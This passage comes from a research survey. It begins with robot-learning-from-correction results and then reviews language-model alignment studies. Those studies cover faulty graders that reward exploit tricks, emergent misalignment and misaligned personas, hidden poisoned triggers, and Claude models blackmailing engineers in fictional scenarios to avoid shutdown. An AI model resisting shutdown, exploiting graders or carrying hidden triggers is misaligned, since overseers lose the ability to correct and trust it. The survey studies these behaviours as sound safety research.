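| Arm teachers, as in training | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 3.69 | 0.001 |
| Arm teachers, no noise | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 3.86 | 0.01 |
| Arm teachers, 50% noise and bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 3.25 | 0.16 |
| Arm teachers, unexpected preferences | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

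StROL did best when people behaved as they had in training. Heavy noise and bias removed its advantage in the driving simulation but not with the arm. A wrong prior removed its advantage in both, and with the arm its remaining difference from the original rule and the two filters was not statistically significant. For drivers with unexpected preferences, the repository lists an error of 0.10 for StROL and about 1 for every other method, but the paper reports no advantage for StROL, so the 0.10 is probably a misprint.

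The averages can hide serious failures. With heavy noise and bias, StROL's regret on the arm averaged 0.16, but with a spread of 0.83. The figures would be roughly the same if 96 of the 100 teachers ended with no regret and the other four with a regret of 4.

Every simulated run started from the average of the prior, so these tests did not compare different starting beliefs. An extra test in the repository comes closer, because the simulated teacher taught one task for two timesteps and another for the remaining three, so the robot had to recover from what it had just learned. StROL handled this better than the other methods, but both tasks were likely under its prior. In another extra test, StROL had no useful prior but had trained with teachers who had a consistent bias, and it again had the lowest regret. Knowing how people err can therefore help even when the designer doesn't know what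 people want.

In the study with real people, 12 participants each taught a Franka robot arm three tasks with each of three methods. The arm carried a cup across a table that held a plate and a pitcher, and it began each trial with random weights.

| Method | Average regret | Average time spent correcting |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 4.90 | 2.5 s |
| Confidence | 2.42 | 2.2 s |
| StROL | 1.03 | 1.4 s |

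Both differences between StROL and the other methods were statistically significant, and participants found StROL more intuitive to teach. With the other methods, some people gave up after a few corrections, which left the robot with high regret.

The prior included the first two tasks but not the third, in which the robot had to stay away from every object. Mehta and colleagues report consistently lower regret across participants and tasks, but these averages combine all three tasks, so they don't show how much of the advantage remained on the third. The study was also too small to measure rare failures. Even if all 36 StROL trials had been independent and successful, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 8% of such trials fail.

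### Later work on corrections

None of the later studies of physical corrections described here continues the Lyapunov analysis, but in some of them, researchers look for better information instead. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. No learning rule can tell apart two preferences that lead to exactly the same push. To avoid this problem, they have the robot repeat a fixed motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable, so that only the object that moved can explain why it became acceptable.

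In one of their tests, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. None of the models learned from corrections to the robot's motion that only the laptop mattered, but one learned this from edits to the scene. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet run a study with users.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use the moment at which a person steps in as well as the correction itself. They assume that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, though not necessarily the best, and that the robot's behaviour was getting worse before the person intervened. In their analysis of 876 corrections from 120 people, the first assumption was especially useful for inferring the person's goal and the second for predicting when people would intervene. Using both worked well for both purposes,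 even for people whose data the model had not seen.

StROL's simulated teachers, by contrast, choose the push that best corrects the robot's estimate, which a real person can't see. Recordings of real people could make simulated teachers more realistic, but they don't show whether a learner recovers. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) appears to describe the same 120 participants. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their feedback, but it was following a fixed plan, so the data can't show how people respond as a robot's beliefs change.

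*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) presents a method for robots to learn safety constraints from the directions of people's corrections. The paper proves that learning converges exponentially with a finite number of corrections, and that the method can certify when the robot's hypotheses are misspecified. People tested the method in two simulated games and by teaching a Franka robot arm to pour liquid.

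Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, use comparisons instead of pushes and keep the set of reward functions that people's answers have not ruled out. Normally, a single false answer would permanently remove the true reward from this set, so their method allows for a certain share of false answers in each batch. With batches of ten and an allowance of 20%, for example, it keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight answers in each batch. If no batch contains more than two false answers, the true reward provably stays in the set.

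In a simulated walking task with 30% false answers, the rewards learned this way led to a score of 417, compared with 277 for a standard method and 473 for the true reward. The people were simulated too, and the allowance for false answers matched the actual share. The proof covers the set, but the program represents the set with only 16 neural networks, which it finds by gradient-based search. The search can therefore fail to find anything close to the true reward even when the set contains it.

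The allowance for false answers also has to cover the worst batch, not just the average one. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being false, about 32% of batches contain more than two false answers. With an allowance of two, the true reward therefore has only about a 2% chance of remaining in the set after ten batches. Rejected rewards are never restored, so a single batch that exceeds the allowance can exclude the true reward permanently.

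## Experiments on whether language models return to good behaviour after bad training

Researchers who teach a robot can compare its reward estimate with the θ* they chose, because both are short lists of numbers. Nobody can read a language model's values from its billions of weights in the same way. Experiments on language models therefore measure behaviour, such as the share of harmful answers, and test whether it improves after something has made it worse. The weights stay fixed until somebody changes them, so whether a model returns to good behaviour depends on what further training it gets.

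### An equation for training with a faulty grader

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reduces one common kind of training to a single equation and tests the equation on a language model. In this training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and an automatic grader gives each one a mark of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). For programming problems, the grader is usually a set of tests the code must pass. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer by subtracting the group's average mark from the answer's mark and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the marks. Answers with positive scores become more likely, and answers with negative scores become less likely.

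Software tests can miss bugs or reject correct code. Let the grader accept good answers with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and bad answers with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), and let J = TPR − FPR. If p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, the grader accepts a share q = TPR − Jp of all answers, and the marks have standard deviation s = √(q(1 − q)). The equation follows in three steps:

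1. The average mark of a good answer is higher than that of a bad answer by J, so its average score is higher by J/s.
2. GRPO changes the log-odds of a bad answer, log(p/(1 − p)). These fall at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)·J/s, since the model can learn from the difference only if it produces both kinds of answer.
3. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

The result is

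ṗ = −η(J/s)p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning. Apart from J, every factor is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, and p itself serves as a Lyapunov function. If J is zero, p stays where it is on average. If J is negative, the grader favours bad answers and p rises towards 1.

If the grader accepts 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, J is 0.3. At p = 0.5, the share of bad answers then falls at a rate of 0.038η, compared with 0.125η for a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues say that such errors slow training but don't stop it from succeeding, and they estimate that a grader with J = 0.5 needs about twice as much training as a perfect one.

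That estimate is too optimistic for the later stages. With η = 1, the equation predicts that training with a perfect grader takes about 20 units of time to reduce the share of bad answers from 50% to 1%, while training with the faulty grader (J = 0.3) takes about 167. Reducing the share to 0.1% takes 63 units with the perfect grader and about 1,550 with the faulty one. When nearly all answers are good, a perfect grader gives nearly all of them the same mark, so GRPO divides by a small standard deviation and magnifies the rare differences. The faulty grader still rejects 30% of good answers, which keeps the standard deviation large.

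### What the starting point can change

With a positive J, the only start that never recovers is p = 1, where the model produces no good answers for training to reinforce. This corresponds to a Bayesian prior of zero. Starts close to p = 1 recover slowly. With a perfect grader, a model that gives one good answer in 1,000 takes 63 units of time to reach 50%, and a model that gives one in a million takes 2,000. Real training also samples answers in small groups. If each group has eight answers and one answer in a million is good, only about eight groups in a million contain a good answer. In the rest, every answer gets the same mark, so the model learns nothing from them.

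The initial probabilities have more influence on which good answer survives. Rad and colleagues show that when a problem has several good answers, the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the rest. Two models that initially give different good answers most often can therefore both reach p = 0 and still behave differently.

Developers often add a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the one they started with. The penalty replaces the two end points with a single equilibrium between them, which training reaches from every start strictly between 0 and 1. This limits both the damage from a bad grader and the benefit of a good one. If the penalty's strength is a tenth of η and the reference model gives bad answers half the time, a perfect grader leaves about 7% bad answers, and a grader with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.6 raises the share only to about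 62%.

All these results assume that the grader is equally likely to accept any bad answer, but real graders accept some kinds of bad answer more often than others. For example, a grader might accept 70% of good answers and reject nearly all bad ones, but always accept one rare trick. At first J is close to 0.7, and training removes the ordinary bad answers. Once only good answers and the trick remain, J is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the equation predicts that the trick will replace the good answers. Measuring J at the start of training would not reveal this.

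### The coding experiments

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the software tests' verdicts as correct and reversed some at random. Each run lasted 1,410 training steps, with eight answers per problem and no penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems at the first attempt. The table shows the share it solved after training.

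| Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J, even on problems outside the training set. The claim about fate remains untested, because the runs ended while the results still differed. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where longer runs would end.

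The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict an advantage for the grader that accepts every good answer and 70% of bad ones, which did worse. The full equation explains the result better. At p = 0.872, the model's average at the start, J/s is about 1.56 for the grader that rejects 70% of good answers and 0.68 for the other. The model therefore learns more than twice as fast from the grader that rejects good answers, and that grader keeps its advantage until half the answers are good.

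The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than predicted. According to the equation, accuracy should have changed between three and eight times more slowly than in the runs with J = 0.3, but the loss was about four to seven times as large as the gains in those runs. One possible cause is that a failing model writes longer answers. The training software scores answers over the length limit as zero, including those that might have been correct, which pushes J down further.

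Nobody then retrained the collapsed model with a good grader, so the experiment shows how a model is damaged but not whether it recovers. The equation predicts that it would recover, but slowly. If every problem had the same share of good answers, going from 0.16% back to 12.8% with a perfect grader would take about 29 times as long as the original rise from 12.8% to 20.8%.

### Random changes to the weights

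In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues disturbed four open models more directly, by altering their weights. The models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, were Mistral, Vicuna and two versions of Llama. The researchers chose a random direction, scaled it to the size of each layer, and moved the weights along it in small steps. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse, detecting refusals by key phrases such as apologies.

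Small changes made almost no difference to the refusals. Beyond a certain distance, the models suddenly stopped refusing, although they still wrote fluent text. Peng and colleagues call the safe area a "safety basin". General ability declined gradually as the changes grew, with no such flat area.

They also defined a score called VISAGE. It measures how far the rate of harmful answers stays below its maximum, averaged over random changes of up to half the weights' size. This score can reveal differences that an ordinary test misses. With their weights unchanged, Llama 2 failed to refuse one request from a longer list of 520 harmful ones and Llama 3 failed to refuse two, but Llama 3 had the better score. Vicuna failed to refuse only 13, yet had the worst score of the four models. Peng and colleagues found that models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning (further training on a small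 dataset).

*AsFT* (2025) defines the safety basin as the set of bounded weight changes for which a measure of harmfulness stays below a threshold. Despite its name, the basin differs from a region of attraction because its definition includes no learning rule, so nothing pulls a displaced model back to the centre. The model remains safe after a small weight change, but a series of small changes in the same direction can take it out of the basin.

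Results for random directions, like those for random starting points, are weak evidence about chosen ones. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change half as large as the weights typically moves the model along the most harmful direction by only about six millionths of the weights' size. Fine-tuning on harmful examples instead moves the weights in a harmful direction. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to undermine the refusals of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model. In their own tests, fine-tuning on harmful data took models out of the basin, while a mixture of harmful and safe data could keep them inside.

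### Earlier training as a pull

Fine-tuned models show something like a pull towards their earlier training, though not necessarily towards good behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. A pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour when developers try to align it, and the more deeply they align it, the faster it returns to that behaviour when they fine-tune it in the opposite direction.

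Ji and colleagues' theorem describes a model trained on a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, and a small one, such as the alignment data. They measure the model's fit to each by how compactly it could encode the text. When the model is then trained on a little new data, its fit to both datasets worsens, in inverse proportion to their size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as much. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

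The proof treats the model as if it compressed all three datasets together. Developers usually fine-tune on the new data alone, so the theorem is more an idealised explanation than a prediction. But experiments on models of several types and sizes showed a similar pattern, with aligned behaviour deteriorating quickly under further fine-tuning until the model was near its pretrained state, and then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

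The theorem depends only on the sizes of the datasets, so the pull can help or harm. A model whose earlier training was mostly good should tend to lose the effects of a small amount of later bad training, but a model given a little good training after many bad examples should tend to lose the good behaviour. In control-theory terms, the target of this pull is whatever most of the data taught, which may be far from θ*.

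Developers can try to change the behaviour a model falls back on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. It concluded that safety training had not covered situations in which a model acts on its own with software tools, so the models fell back on expectations about AI learned from pretraining text, including science fiction. In one such scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

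Kutasov and colleagues trained models on new documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories dealt with blackmail, but with a large, well-constructed set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, they continued training four versions of a smaller model, using reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make them harmless. The versions that had read the documents kept their advantage throughout. This is evidence that the improvement withstands one normal kind of later training, but that training was aimed at good behaviour, so the test does not show that the improvement would withstand bad training.

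Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about different statements of intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Identical feedback would have brought two copies of a contracting learner together whatever their starting beliefs, but here the difference lasted at least until training ended. Good behaviour on the shared training data therefore did not determine which values a model acquired.

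### Reversing broad misalignment

Bad training on a narrow task sometimes also affects a model's behaviour on other tasks. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after several kinds of bad training, including reinforcement learning, and in models that had received no safety training.

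The paper also reports the clearest case of a return to good behaviour. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of good data reversed the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. Both the bad and the good training changed behaviour far beyond what their data covered. This may be because bad training mostly strengthens something the model already contains. The researchers found patterns of activity in the model that they interpret as misaligned personas. One, a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect on behaviour, and its activity could be used to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. If bad training mainly strengthens one such pattern, a little good training may be enough to weaken it.

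Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by changing the strength of individual patterns in four open models while the models ran. Strengthening a bad pattern made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. Adjusting single patterns in misaligned models brought their misbehaviour down almost to its original rate. The researchers also searched a million web pages for text linked to these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination.

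This kind of adjustment does not change the weights, so the underlying model is still misaligned and would presumably misbehave again if the adjustment stopped. A test that only counts bad answers would give the adjusted model the same score as a model that had returned to its earlier state.

Later work suggests that training can also get around a block on a pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which a penalty on such patterns worked at first, but a second pass through the same data misaligned the model anyway. In another experiment, training encoded the unwanted trait in patterns that were not penalised. The paper's own method removes the relevant directions completely instead of penalising them, and with this method the misalignment did not reappear on the second pass.

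One way to look for hidden differences is to expose a repaired model to bad training again and see whether it relapses more or less easily than before. The same paper discusses an experiment in which repaired models seemed somewhat more resistant to relapse. But the safe answers in the repair data differed in length from the others, and the resistance disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. The resistance had come from this accidental difference in length rather than from a lasting change in the model.

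### How far a correction spreads

A developer can correct only the mistakes that appear in training, and hopes the correction will also apply elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of correcting Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

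| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, where the AI resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, where the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In that dataset the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, yet the model trained on it behaved just as well when it had to act. That model also did best on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training on scenarios close to the test can therefore make the test less useful without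 correcting the wider problem.

The advice data also bear on the informal argument that a nearly right system can help to correct itself. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the data, even though it misbehaved in 22% of the scenarios. In the last and most important step, it rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. The model could recognise and write better answers than it would have acted on, but people supplied the principles and designed the procedure.

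Opus 4.5's score of zero applies only to the scenarios Kutasov and colleagues tested. They say their audits cannot rule out situations in which the model would take catastrophic action, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

Later experience at the same company was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who had selected the most successful of many datasets and whose early attempts mostly generalized poorly too. A developer therefore cannot assume that a correction has generalized and has to test it each time.

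Such tests may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to detect bad intentions by reading what a model writes. Lindsey's team is responding with monitors that examine the model's internal activity.

Adding good data can make a language model behave worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a model learned almost nothing from a set of poisoned examples alone, but acquired a hidden bad behaviour when researchers added clean examples of a similar kind. The behaviour appeared mainly when a prompt shared a distinctive feature with the poisoned data. By contrast, more good data always help a learner that averages its feedback, because they dilute the bad.

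They propose that the clean examples provide a contrast. When every example has the distinctive feature, nothing in the data links the bad behaviour to that feature in particular. Clean examples without the feature let the model learn what distinguishes the poisoned ones. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect, and the poisoned examples had to reach a minimum number. The finding doesn't contradict the successful repairs of emergent misalignment, where good data reversed the bad behaviour that researchers measured. But it means that screening each dataset separately can miss a danger that arises only when they are combined. A developer who repairs a model with good data could see normal behaviour on every standard test, while prompts that resemble the original bad data would still trigger the bad behaviour.
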